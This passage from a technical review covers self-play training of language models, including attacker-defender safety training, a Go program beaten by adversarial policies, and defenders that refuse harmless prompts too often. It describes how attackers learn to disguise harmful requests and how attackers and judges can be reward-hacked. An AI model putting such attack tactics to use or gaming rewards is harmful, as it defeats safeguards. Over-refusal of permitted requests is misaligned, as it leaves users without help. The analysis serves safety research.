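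The evidence for the paradox is weak. Both Python runs ended near zero, so they differ only in how fast they got there, and the study includes no repeats with other random seeds. On the twin task, the solver ended at 0.18 when the proposer lacked ground truth and 0.38 when the proposer had it. The explanation also fits poorly with the claim in the study's introduction that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. A developer who has ground truth should still give it to the proposer, as well as to the solver.

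### Letting a few bad programs through

Pu and colleagues also tested a partly open gate that let a fixed fraction of the failed programs into training, using self-consistency for the solver and claimed outputs for the proposer. When they raised this leak rate from 0 to 5%, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy on output prediction fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but it was 0.004 at 40%.

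The average score across several kinds of test hid the collapse. At a leak rate of 40%, the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, because it included easier and less closely related tasks. A developer should therefore track scores on a test of the exact skill that the loop trains, along with the gap on a sample of training tasks, which gave the earliest warning.

The share of bad tasks in training depends on both the leak rate, which is the fraction of bad proposals that pass the check, and how many proposals are bad. Suppose the leak rate is 5% and all good proposals pass. Bad tasks then make up about 5% of admitted tasks if half of all proposals are bad, but 31% if nine in ten are. The training data can therefore get much worse as the proposer gets worse, even if the check's error rate stays constant.

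*Survive or Collapse* also describes the gate with Youden's index, the share of valid tasks it admits minus the share of invalid tasks it admits. A perfect gate scores 1, and a gate that ignores validity scores 0. At a leak rate of 40%, the index is still 0.6, whereas Rad and colleagues put the danger point at 0 in theoretical work on fixed tasks. Pu and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since the invalid tasks admitted change what the proposer writes next. The comparison is loose, though, because Rad and colleagues studied errors in marking answers, not in admitting tasks.

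Opening the gate later did not help. One run used the strict gate for 150 steps and then a 5% leak. Its accuracy stayed close to the strict run's until step 400, but by step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. Oddly, this is also much worse than the run with a 5% leak from the start. Chance differences between runs may be large, so the exact thresholds in the sweep deserve less trust than its general shape.

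The strict gate can also leave the solver without enough new tasks. Late in the run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool, and learning stalled once the solver had exhausted the stored tasks. Letting bad programs through didn't fix this shortage. Pu and colleagues blame the requirement that tasks match the solver's level, and suggest adding outside tasks from time to time.

### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

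Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate keeps training stable whatever the reward, and that no reward does so without a gate. Their Python results support both claims, but on the twin task, ground truth prevented collapse without a gate. They reply that the invented language itself acts as a gate, since it can't produce ambiguous outputs. That is reasonable, but it weakens the claim, because a ground-truth reward needs tasks with definite answers, and an explicit filter is only one way to get them.

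The gated runs with self-consistency also used outside information. The solver never saw the correct outputs, but an interpreter had run every program before the solver practised on it. A developer with such an interpreter already has the answers, and using them as the reward gave the best Python result. The finding would be most useful for tasks that are easy to check for validity but hard to solve, and none of the seven runs used such tasks.

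### R-Zero's questions stop making sense

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, checked whether the questions that pass R-Zero's gate are valid. They ran R-Zero for five rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base and had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge 200 questions from each round. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

The agreement filter increased the share of invalid questions. It kept questions on which 30% to 80% of the solver's answers agreed, and only 27.64% of the fifth-round questions that passed were valid. These figures imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one, so the filter's Youden index was below zero.

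This is the opposite of the quality control that Huang and colleagues expected, probably because a solver tends to give the same answer each time to valid questions it can answer, so the filter discards many of them as too easy. When a question is missing a condition, the solver's answers often split between two or three readings, which puts the question in the accepted range. The proposer's reward also favours such questions. In a larger collection of invalid questions from these rounds, the most common faults were contradictions (29%), having no solution (27%) and ambiguity (24%).

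To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained the model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original version, and GPT-5.6 Sol repaired them for the second, changing their difficulty as little as possible. Performance was similar early on, but the model trained on the repaired set ended with an average of 49.91 on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 46.54 for the original set.

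The untrained model scored 46.17, so training on the original set barely helped. The repaired set may have done better because the invalid questions in the original had cancelled out the benefit of the valid ones, or because it had 507 more valid questions. A third run on the 766 valid questions alone would have shown which explanation was right.

### The same exercise in different words

A valid question can still teach the solver nothing new. To discourage repetition, R-Zero groups the questions in a batch by BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and reduces the proposer's reward for each question by its group's share of the batch. If 22% of a batch has nearly identical wording, the reward for each of those questions falls by 0.22. The proposer can cut that penalty to 0.01 by rewording the questions so that they fall evenly into 22 groups.

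By the fifth round, three types of exercise made up 59.5% of the questions that Li and colleagues sampled from the training data, and BLEU-based grouping had split the most common type into 22 groups.

### R-Quest: teaching the solver to reject questions

Li and colleagues' system, R-Quest, adds checks for validity and novelty. To prepare the validity check, they collected questions from five rounds of R-Zero. GPT-5.6 Sol marked each question as valid or invalid and solved the valid ones. They then trained the solver on 1,943 of these questions. The solver earns 1 for answering correctly or for correctly declaring a question invalid, loses 0.5 for rejecting a valid question, and normally earns 0 otherwise.

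During self-play, the solver responds nine times to each new question. If more than half of the responses declare it invalid, the question stays out of training and the proposer receives a negative reward, equal to ½ minus the share of rejections. For example, seven rejections out of nine give a reward of −0.28. If the question passes, the solver answers it ten more times, and the proposer's reward depends on how those answers split, as in R-Zero.

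To check novelty, a frozen copy of the original model compares each question with eight others drawn at random from the same batch. If it classifies any of them as the same kind of exercise, the proposer gets no reward. When a type makes up a share *p* of the batch, a question of that type has a probability of about (1 − *p*)⁸ of passing, which is 66% for a type with a 5% share and 17% for one with a 20% share. The proposer's average reward per question therefore falls as a type becomes more common. Unlike the validity check, the novelty check affects only the proposer's reward, so a repeated question can still enter the solver's training.

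With a stricter novelty check that used sixteen comparisons, the five most common types made up 16.8% of the fourth round's training questions instead of 30.0%, but the solver did worse at maths throughout. Li and colleagues suspect that the check also removed harder versions of familiar exercises, which the solver could have learned from.

### Ten rounds

Over ten rounds, R-Zero's maths average peaked at 49.10 in the third round and then fell to 34.60, while R-Quest reached its best score, 51.92, in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol judged at least 94.5% of R-Quest's questions valid from the fourth round on. By the tenth round, the solver's majority answer, which served as the training label, was right on 54.69% of R-Quest's valid questions but only 2.06% of R-Zero's, so R-Zero was training its solver almost entirely on wrong answers.

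The validity check mattered more than the novelty check. R-Quest collapsed in the later rounds when the validity check was removed. It declined more slowly without the novelty check and still performed better than the starting model.

R-Quest's solver learned to recognize bad questions from GPT-5.6 Sol's labels, so the paper does not show that a model can learn this by itself. The solver also kept practising on those labels, which made up 10% of its training data in every round. This practice may be essential. Over five rounds, a version with a frozen validity judge scored 49.93 in maths, no better than the version with no validity check (50.27), although it did somewhat better on code and general reasoning. The rival methods had no such labels, so R-Quest's lead over them partly reflects outside help. GPT-5.6 Sol also measured the share of valid questions, so any systematic errors in its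 validity judgments would affect both the training and that measurement. The maths benchmarks are scored against their own answers instead.

The solver also became quick to reject. On held-out questions in the tenth round, it rejected 86.4% of the invalid ones, and its average accuracy over the two kinds was 72.9%, so it must have accepted only about 59% of the valid ones. The reward encourages this because an attempt at a question the solver can't solve gets nothing, while rejecting it gives a higher average reward whenever the chance of a flaw is above one third. If that chance is 40%, for example, a rejection gets 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.1, on average. The gate may therefore discard many of the hard but valid questions that are most useful for training the solver. A larger penalty for wrongly rejecting a question would reduce this bias but let more flawed questions through.

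### OCNR: novelty compared with past training

R-Quest compares questions only within a batch, so an exercise type can disappear and return in a later round without penalty. *OCNR* (2026) addresses this by keeping a record of the questions the solver has already trained on. A small detector learns to recognize them from the solver's internal representations, and the proposer receives a bonus for questions that don't resemble them. Because the comparison uses these representations, merely rewording a question should gain the proposer less than it does under BLEU. *OCNR* reports that models improve over many more rounds with this method than with ordinary self-play.

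In Li and colleagues' five-round comparison, *OCNR*'s method scored 49.57 in maths, against 49.10 for R-Zero, 49.82 for R-Diverse and 51.64 for R-Quest. Li and colleagues rebuilt *OCNR*'s method from its published description, and five rounds are too few to test a method meant to prevent late decline. Still, checking for novelty can't replace checking for validity, because a contradictory question may look unlike anything the solver has seen. R-Quest eventually collapsed when it used only its novelty check.

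### Choosing a gate when no program can check the task

A program can sometimes check part of a task even when it can't check the whole task. It can confirm that a document contains the passage quoted in a question, or that a software tool exists and accepts the arguments in a tool-calling task. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use tools, removes duplicates from its generated tasks, cross-checks them and orders them by difficulty before the solver trains on them.

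Another useful test is to remove the material a question is supposed to be about. *Video-Zero* (2026) compares how often the solver agrees with the proposer's answer with and without the video. If the video makes no difference, the question probably doesn't depend on it. The same test would work for documents, though it can't detect a wrong answer key. *Video-Zero* also keeps the 30% to 80% agreement filter, so it may have R-Zero's problem with ambiguous questions.

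If no such test exists, the developer needs some outside judgment of which questions make sense. R-Quest needed about 2,000 labelled examples, few enough for people to write if a stronger model isn't available or isn't reliable on the subject. R-Few, from Yu and colleagues, instead puts human-written questions in the proposer's prompt and in the solver's training data. This method needs no examples of bad questions, but it gives the solver no practice at rejecting them. Nobody has compared the two approaches directly, and a developer could use both.

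Any gate is worth testing on a sample of questions drawn before filtering. Suppose people mark 200 questions and find 100 valid and 100 invalid. If 40 of the valid ones and 60 of the invalid ones pass the gate, it has lowered the valid share from 50% to 40%, and the developer should change it even if it improves the mix of difficulty. A sample of 200 gives the overall valid share to within about 7 percentage points. The test needs repeating every few rounds, because questions can start out mostly valid, as R-Zero's did, and get worse later. The labels also need checking against hidden answers, like those in Zhou's audit of judges, because training on a valid question with a wrong label still teaches the model an error.

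An agreement filter may still help control difficulty if it runs after the validity check, as it does in R-Quest. If the share of valid tasks keeps falling anyway, the developer should stop training and return to an earlier version of the model. R-Zero's best version came from the third round, and by the tenth the model was 11.6 points worse at maths than before training.

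## Training an attacker and a defender together for safety

In safety training, the tasks are attacks on the model. Developers often collect attacks that work on a finished model, retrain the model on them, and repeat the process, so the model is always prepared for the previous batch of attacks. Training an attacker and a defender together keeps the attacks up to date, but it also gives each an easy way to raise its score. The attacker is supposed to disguise a given harmful request but can ask for something else instead, and the defender can refuse everything.

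### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had a single language model attack and defend. Their system, Self-RedTeam, plays each round as follows:

1. The attacker receives a seed, which is either a plain harmful request or a harmless request with similar wording.
2. It reasons privately and rewrites the seed. A harmful seed should become better disguised, while a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
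3. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt, reasons privately and answers.
4. A judge, the 7-billion-parameter classifier WildGuard, decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.

The defender gains or loses one amount for a harmless or harmful answer, and another for refusing or answering appropriately. If each amount is 1 point, its scores are:

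| Defender's answer | Prompt judged harmful | Prompt judged harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +2 | 0 |
| Harmless, without refusing | 0 | +2 |
| Harmful | −2 | 0 |

The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's. If every seed were harmful, a defender that refused everything would always earn the full 2 points. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, it averages only 1. The attacker also earns a bonus if the judge puts its prompt in the same class as the seed, harmful or harmless, which keeps the mix balanced. Both roles earn a small reward for following the required format.

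Because both roles update the same weights, the researchers standardize each role's rewards separately. Suppose most attacks succeed early on, so the attacker averages +1 and the defender −1. If training compared every output with a single average, it would reinforce nearly every attack, including weak ones, and discourage nearly every answer, including good ones. With separate averages, training compares each output only with others from the same role.

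These scores don't measure how good a harmless answer is, so the researchers mixed in ordinary training on answers that the original model had written. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 36.9% to 21.0% without this addition and rose to 38.1% with it.

### A theorem about the end of training

Liu and colleagues also prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every possible prompt safely. In the proof, an unsafe answer scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a plain refusal scores exactly 0. The argument has two steps:

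1. Suppose the defender answers some prompt unsafely. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's score to −1. At equilibrium the attacker has no better option than its current one, so the equilibrium score must already be −1.
2. The defender could instead refuse everything and score 0. It would gain by switching, so the two players were not at an equilibrium after all.

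The theorem describes an endpoint but doesn't show that training reaches it. It also doesn't guarantee that the defender is useful, since a defender that refuses everything satisfies the theorem's conclusion. "Safe" here means safe according to the judge, even when the judge is wrong.

The practical scores also fit the theorem imperfectly. A good disguise makes the judge take a prompt for harmless, and with equal weights, a harmful answer to that prompt then scores 0, the same as a refusal. Giving more weight to harm than to refusal would fix this.

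Sampling weakens the guarantee further. The proof treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The proof then guarantees only an average score of at least 0 on each prompt. A defender that answers a prompt unsafely 30% of the time, scoring -1 for unsafe answers and +1 for the rest, averages 0.4. If the defender averages 0 on another prompt, the attacker does better by sending that one, so training never corrects the unsafe answers to the first.

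The extra rewards for format and faithfulness are not part of the zero-sum score. Liu and colleagues treat them as limits on which attackers and defenders may play, and argue that the theorem still applies unchanged. But one of these limits bars the defender from refusing harmless requests, while the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything. Repairing the proof would require assuming that some permitted defender can refuse every harmful request and safely answer every harmless one. That is roughly what the researchers hope training will produce, so the theorem is better read as a motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

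### Training only one side

To test whether the two roles need to be trained together, the researchers also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. It found one approach that worked and kept using it, which makes sense because a fixed defender never learns to resist that approach. GPT-4o sorted about 250 prompts from this attacker and about 250 from the self-play attacker into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against the fixed defender wrapped the request in a detailed story in 86.3% of its prompts, while no tactic accounted for more than 29.8% of the self-play attacker's prompts.

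The attacker trained alone also often failed to write prompts in the same class as the seed, harmful or harmless. Only about 60% of its prompts matched, and with equal numbers of harmful and harmless seeds, an attacker that ignored the seed would match it about 50% of the time.

The self-play attacker's prompts were 17.8% more varied than those of the attacker trained alone, as measured by similarity in meaning, but only about 4% more varied than the untrained model's. Self-play seems mainly to have prevented a loss of variety. Liu and colleagues also report that the untrained model assigns much lower probability to the self-play prompts, but this adds little evidence because they attribute the comparison figure to the attacker-only model in one place and to the untrained model in another.

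Training only the defender produced the opposite pattern. Its training scores rose quickly to near-perfect harmlessness, and it beat the self-play defender at deciding when to refuse. It then did worse on some outside tests. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, for versions that also received the ordinary training on conversations:

| Model | Test | Before training | Defender only | Self-play |
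|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | WildJailbreak | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | DAN | 51.7% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | WildJailbreak | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DAN | 39.0% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WildJailbreak | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DAN | 54.0% | 23.0% | 23.9% |

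Self-play did better on WildJailbreak every time. That dataset also supplied the plain seed prompts for training, although the test used its disguised prompts. Self-play had no advantage on DAN, a set of prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona without rules.

The comparison also can't show that the attacker has to keep learning. The defender-only runs seem to have used the seeds unchanged, while self-play added disguised versions and so had 50% more training examples. Disguised prompts from an attacker that never improved might have helped just as much.

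### AdvGame: swapping the rewards

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, includes a test of that question with small open models. Its system, AdvGame, differs from Self-RedTeam mainly in that the attacker and defender are separate models and the game is not zero-sum.

For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts, and a judge discards any that no longer express the seed's intent. The defender answers each remaining prompt twice. If the seed was harmless, the judge prefers the answer that complies more fully. If it was harmful, the judge prefers the answer that better deflects the request by engaging with the subject and offering safe related information without the harmful details. DPO then trains the defender to favour the preferred answers.

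Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker by swapping the defender's criteria. The attacker wins by getting compliance on a harmful seed or a deflection on a harmless one. They argue that simply reversing the defender's reward would make the attacker's job too easy, because it could win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a useful reply.

Suppose a judge scores an answer from 0 to 10 for compliance and separately for deflection. The rewards on a harmful seed might then look like this:

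| Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward, zero-sum | Attacker's reward, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Deflects well | 9 | −9 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the zero-sum rule, gibberish is worth as much to the attacker as a successful attack. Under the swapped rule, it is worth nothing.

The objection applies only partly to Self-RedTeam's actual scores. If the defender answers a harmful prompt with gibberish, the reply would normally count as harmless and not a refusal, so the attacker would get 0, compared with −2 for a refusal and +2 for a harmful answer. If the defender answers a harmless prompt with gibberish, it would get the maximum score.

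### What made the difference

AdvGame's defenders resisted attacks much better than Self-RedTeam's. The following attack success rates are for Qwen2.5 7B, with GPT-4o deciding whether an answer was harmful:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame, attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
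| AdvGame, answers judged one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| AdvGame, no moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

The fourth row answers the question that Self-RedTeam left open. This attacker learned only to produce prompts in the right format, yet its defender achieved 82% to 99% of the full system's improvement, depending on the test. Training the attacker is still worthwhile, since it halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, but most of the benefit came from practising on disguised prompts under a good judge.

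How the judge compared answers mattered more. In the full system, it sees both answers together. When it scored each answer separately, the training curves looked better for both the attacker and the defender, but the finished defender was less safe and less useful. A smaller judge also produced higher rewards, which Paulus and colleagues take as a possible sign of reward hacking. Side-by-side judging probably helps because the judge doesn't have to keep a consistent scale from one prompt to the next. With GRPO, however, it improved safety but made the model noticeably less useful, so the researchers used separate scores for their main GRPO results.

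The effect of the moving average also depends on the learning method. In the full system, which uses DPO, a copy of each model with averaged weights writes the prompts and answers, while training updates the latest weights. Without the averaging, attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded almost six times as often. With GRPO, however, adding a moving average raised the attack success rate from 22.3% to 55.6%. DPO can learn from pairs that a slightly different model wrote, whereas GRPO works best on the current model's own outputs. A developer who switches between the two methods would therefore need to test this safeguard again.

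None of these ablations isolates the two choices that Paulus and colleagues criticize, zero-sum rewards and shared weights. AdvGame with GRPO is the closest thing to a comparison, since it changes both and keeps a similar learning method. It beat Self-RedTeam on all three tests of disguised attacks in the table but did worse on plain harmful requests, which succeeded 8.4% of the time on HarmBench, compared with 3.8% for Self-RedTeam.

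Even in that comparison, some of AdvGame's lead may come simply from more training with a better judge. AdvGame used a 32-billion-parameter judge for Qwen instead of a 7-billion-parameter classifier. Its runs could take up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs (768 GPU-hours), while Self-RedTeam's took 2 to 4 hours on four GPUs of the same type (8 to 16 GPU-hours).

### One model or two

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for sharing weights between the attacker and the defender. A second model would roughly double the memory needed, which would make the method impractical for some researchers. They also argue that a model attacking itself exposes its own weaknesses, whereas training against a separate attacker may make the defender resistant only to the kinds of attack that attacker tends to use.

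Paulus and colleagues reply that the two roles interfere. Training the same weights to both write attacks and refuse them can make the attacker refuse to write attacks. This happened in Self-RedTeam with Llama 3.1 8B, whose attacker refused to rewrite 25.27% of the seeds. A version of Llama without its safety training refused 7.21%, and none of the Qwen models refused more than 0.11%. The Llama defender still improved despite its attacker's refusals.

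AdvGame avoids the problem by using the Llama version without safety training as the attacker. With the shared-weights method, the defender would have to start from that unsafe version too. When Liu and colleagues started there, training reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 99.1% to 24.0%.

A shared model also keeps its skill at writing attacks after training, and anyone who finds the right instructions may be able to use that skill. Liu and colleagues recommend restricting access to the trained weights, running a separate safety classifier, and telling the model to reject instructions that resemble the attacker's. With two models, the developer can release the defender and keep the attacker for testing. If memory allows, separate models seem safer, though nobody has shown that sharing weights by itself makes the defender worse.

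### When the attack loses its purpose

A judge can also count an attack as successful when the attacker didn't get what it was asked for. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in EvoSafety, a system that leaves the target model unchanged. Its attacker draws on a library of known attack methods. Its defender, a separate 3-billion-parameter model, looks up similar past attacks and then writes a short safety instruction to place before each prompt. The attacker and defender take turns training.

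A safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, rates the target's answer 0 if it is safe, ½ if it is controversial and 1 if it is unsafe. The classifier gives unsafe text a high rating on any subject, so when this rating was the attacker's whole reward, the attacker overfitted to it and could score highly with prompts whose answers had little to do with the original request. A defender trained on such prompts mostly practices on whatever gets the highest ratings, and gets little practice on the requests the developer chose.

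EvoSafety's remedy is to give the attacker the classifier's rating as its reward only if its prompt is similar enough to the original request, and no reward otherwise. Some earlier systems compared the request with the target's answer instead, so they had to run the target even on useless prompts. EvoSafety saves that computation by checking the prompt first.

The finished attacker succeeded an average of 92.8% of the time against five target models as judged by Qwen3Guard, and 86.3% as judged by GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training. Attack methods that had never trained against Qwen3Guard showed gaps of up to 34.5 points, so this 6.5-point gap alone isn't a sign of overfitting. The results are consistent with the check working but don't measure its effect, and the main ablations remove the attack library and the defender's memory rather than the check.

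The right threshold is also hard to choose. A strict threshold penalizes the most inventive attacks, because a good disguise makes a prompt look different from the request, while a loose one accepts prompts that keep the subject but change the purpose. For example, a question about how the police investigate a type of fraud may closely resemble a request for help committing it.

Self-RedTeam's bonus is weaker still, because it checks only whether a prompt stays harmful or harmless, so a prompt about one crime counts as faithful to a seed about another. AdvGame has the most direct safeguard of the three. Its judge first compares the intent of the prompt and the seed, then grades the answers against the seed instead of the rewritten prompt, so an answer to a different question should get the attacker little reward. This still relies on a language model to recognize intent, and training rewards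 the attacker for finding cases that model gets wrong.

### Defenders that refuse too much

The defender's shortcut is to refuse more often, which is easier to miss because it makes the model look safer on every test of harmful prompts. Liu and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much the choice of test matters. WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts built like attacks, while XSTest includes harmless questions that contain alarming words.

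| Version | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless questions answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.5% | 98.4% | 92.4% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 2.4% | 52.8% | 98.5% |
| Self-play with private reasoning | 14.0% | 85.2% | 96.7% |
| The same, plus ordinary conversations | 21.4% | 93.6% | 94.9% |

Without private reasoning, the model stopped almost every attack but failed to answer nearly half of the harmless prompts that resembled one. On XSTest alone, over-refusal would have appeared to decrease. The model had apparently learned to recognize the form of an attack and refuse any prompt that had it, regardless of content. Reasoning before answering let it consider the content, but as it became more helpful, it also let more attacks through. With Qwen2.5 14B, the version without reasoning still answered 94.8%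 of these harmless prompts, so a developer can't assume that a recipe that works on one model family will work on another.

AdvGame also made its Llama defender refuse more of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. The defender answered 69.9% of them, down from 98.8%, although its XSTest score rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. With GRPO, the WildJailbreak figure dropped to 45.6%. Paulus and colleagues think the Llama attacker was too weak to write convincing harmless prompts that look like attacks, so the defender got too little practice answering them. They suggest adding such prompts from another source, but did not test this.

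In EvoSafety, a defender rewarded only for blocking harmful requests could settle on one generic refusal instruction for every input, so Zhang and colleagues added grade-school maths problems to its training. The defender receives 0 if the target model answers incorrectly, and at least 0.8 if it answers correctly, plus up to 0.2 for brevity. For example, a correct answer that uses a quarter of the permitted length receives 0.95. The researchers chose problems that the target model nearly always solves, so they included the brevity bonus to give GRPO differences in reward to learn from.

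The resulting defender reduced the average success rate of attacks to 11.6%, compared with 19.9% for the strongest rival, and hardly affected the target's scores on maths and general knowledge. But maths problems look nothing like attacks, so a defender could pass these tests by learning to leave ordinary exam questions alone and block anything unusual. The Llama results suggest that both testing and training should include harmless prompts built like attacks.

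### Replaying the defender's failures

A developer can keep the defender from forgetting old attacks by storing its individual failures instead of a pool of past attackers. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in Safety Self-Play, which also uses one model for both roles. The system stores past experience in a pool and replays it during training, favoring cases where the defender earned a low reward.

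The system chooses which attacks to replay using a rule called the upper confidence bound. The rule usually adds a bonus to each item's estimated value, and the bonus shrinks each time the rule picks that item. Here, an attack that often beats the defender has a high value, but the system also replays attacks it has rarely used. The defender therefore keeps training on its hardest cases while still seeing others.

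Wang and colleagues report that the method clearly outperforms training on a fixed set of attacks. Fixed attacks are a fairly weak baseline for any method that generates new ones, so this comparison gives little evidence of how much the replay itself adds.

Replay may also magnify the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly marks a good answer to a harmless prompt as harmful. The defender gets a low reward each time it gives that answer, so the system keeps replaying the prompt until the defender learns to refuse. A real weakness should come up less often as the defender improves, but a misjudged prompt will keep coming up often as long as the defender answers it correctly. People could find such errors with little effort by reading the most frequently replayed cases.

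## Testing a finished run with a fresh opponent and outside checks

To judge a finished run, a developer needs opponents and measurements that played no part in it. Most models end a run with a good record against the opponents they practised on, but that record proves little, because training rewarded the model for beating those opponents, and they may never have tried a strategy that would beat it.

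### Win rates between saved versions

The cheapest check uses the versions saved during training. Here are invented results for four of them, showing how often the version in each row beats the version in each column:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | – | 40% | 45% | 65% | 50% |
| Version 2 | 60% | – | 40% | 45% | 48% |
| Version 3 | 55% | 60% | – | 40% | 52% |
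| Version 4 | 35% | 55% | 60% | – | 50% |

The training record shows only that each version beats its predecessor 60% of the time. If the versions differed only in general strength, the odds would multiply with each step. A 60% win rate means odds of 1.5 to 1, so after three steps version 4 should beat version 1 with odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, and win 77% of the time. It actually wins 35% of the time. The versions' average win rates are all close to 50%, so the later versions are different from the first but no better.

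In a healthy run, the entries below the diagonal are above 50% and rise towards the bottom left corner. If an old version beats the newest one, the matches between them may show which skill the model has lost. Over 100 matches, a result near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so 35% is a clear warning, while 55% could easily be luck. The judge used in training shouldn't decide these matches, because if it favours padding, the table will show steady progress as the answers get longer.

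### A new opponent for a frozen model

This kind of table can't reveal a weakness that all the saved versions share. A stronger test is to freeze the finished model and train a new opponent solely to beat it. Because the model no longer changes, the opponent can keep refining one line of attack until it wins reliably.

The new opponent's win rate is a lower bound on exploitability, because the best possible opponent would win at least as often. A high win rate therefore proves that the model has a weakness, but a low one is only weak evidence that it has none. In the three-style ring, for example, a model that always answers briefly loses to chatty answers 70% of the time, but a tester whose opponent settled on detailed answers would measure a loss rate of just 30%.

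### Beating a superhuman Go program

The best-documented case is in Go, where Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their adversary started from a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any position to help predict its replies, but could not see its weights. An untrained player would lose every game to the full program, so the researchers started with early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

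Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, although it was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. It won by tricking KataGo into ending games too early. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They next trained a new adversary against the patched program.

The new adversary used what the researchers call a cyclic attack, which exploits KataGo's poor evaluation of large ring-shaped groups of stones. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move (roughly, the number of positions it examines), a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo used 10 million visits, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it beat KataGo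 by exploiting a specific weakness, not simply by becoming better at Go.

KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose, so its estimates did not reveal the weakness. People had also used the program for years without reporting it. A tester who stopped after patching the first trick would have missed the more serious one, so it makes sense to block each weakness and search again.

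KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. An updated version won all 50 test games against the old adversary, even with little search. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against this version at 4,096 visits.

### Three defences against new adversaries

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's ongoing training on known attack positions. In the second, an adversary and a defended program took turns training for nine rounds. The third was a program trained with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the weakness came from how convolutional networks process local patterns.

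| Defence | KataGo's or other program's visits per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds, last-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

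The compute figures include training the model that each adversary started from. This explains the last figure, since the transformer program took little compute to train and its adversary started from a model that took a lot. The adversary's additional training against the transformer took less compute than training the transformer itself.

Training on known attacks largely stopped those attacks. After KataGo's developer added positions from two of the adversaries to the training data, one adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to 0%. But another adversary then won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. Most of the successful attacks were variants of the cyclic attack, which a person can easily learn to avoid. The defended programs apparently learned to handle particular examples without learning the general idea.

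The nine-round defence also shows why a table of saved versions should include the starting model. With modest search, the final program beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, so a table limited to those matches would make it look excellent. But the original KataGo beat the final program in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. The results form a loop in which the first cyclic adversary beats the original KataGo, the final program beats that adversary, and the original KataGo beats the final program.

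### Which budget and starting models to report

An attack can also fail because the adversary's training went badly. Three of the nine adversaries in the alternating run did poorly against the programs they were attacking, yet the last-round adversary beat all three programs. The separately trained adversary, which started from an early and weak attacker, won 81% of games against the final program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and more training had stopped helping. The last-round adversary won 59% at 4,096 visits. A tester who had only the separately trained adversary would have concluded that a little extra search made the program nearly safe.

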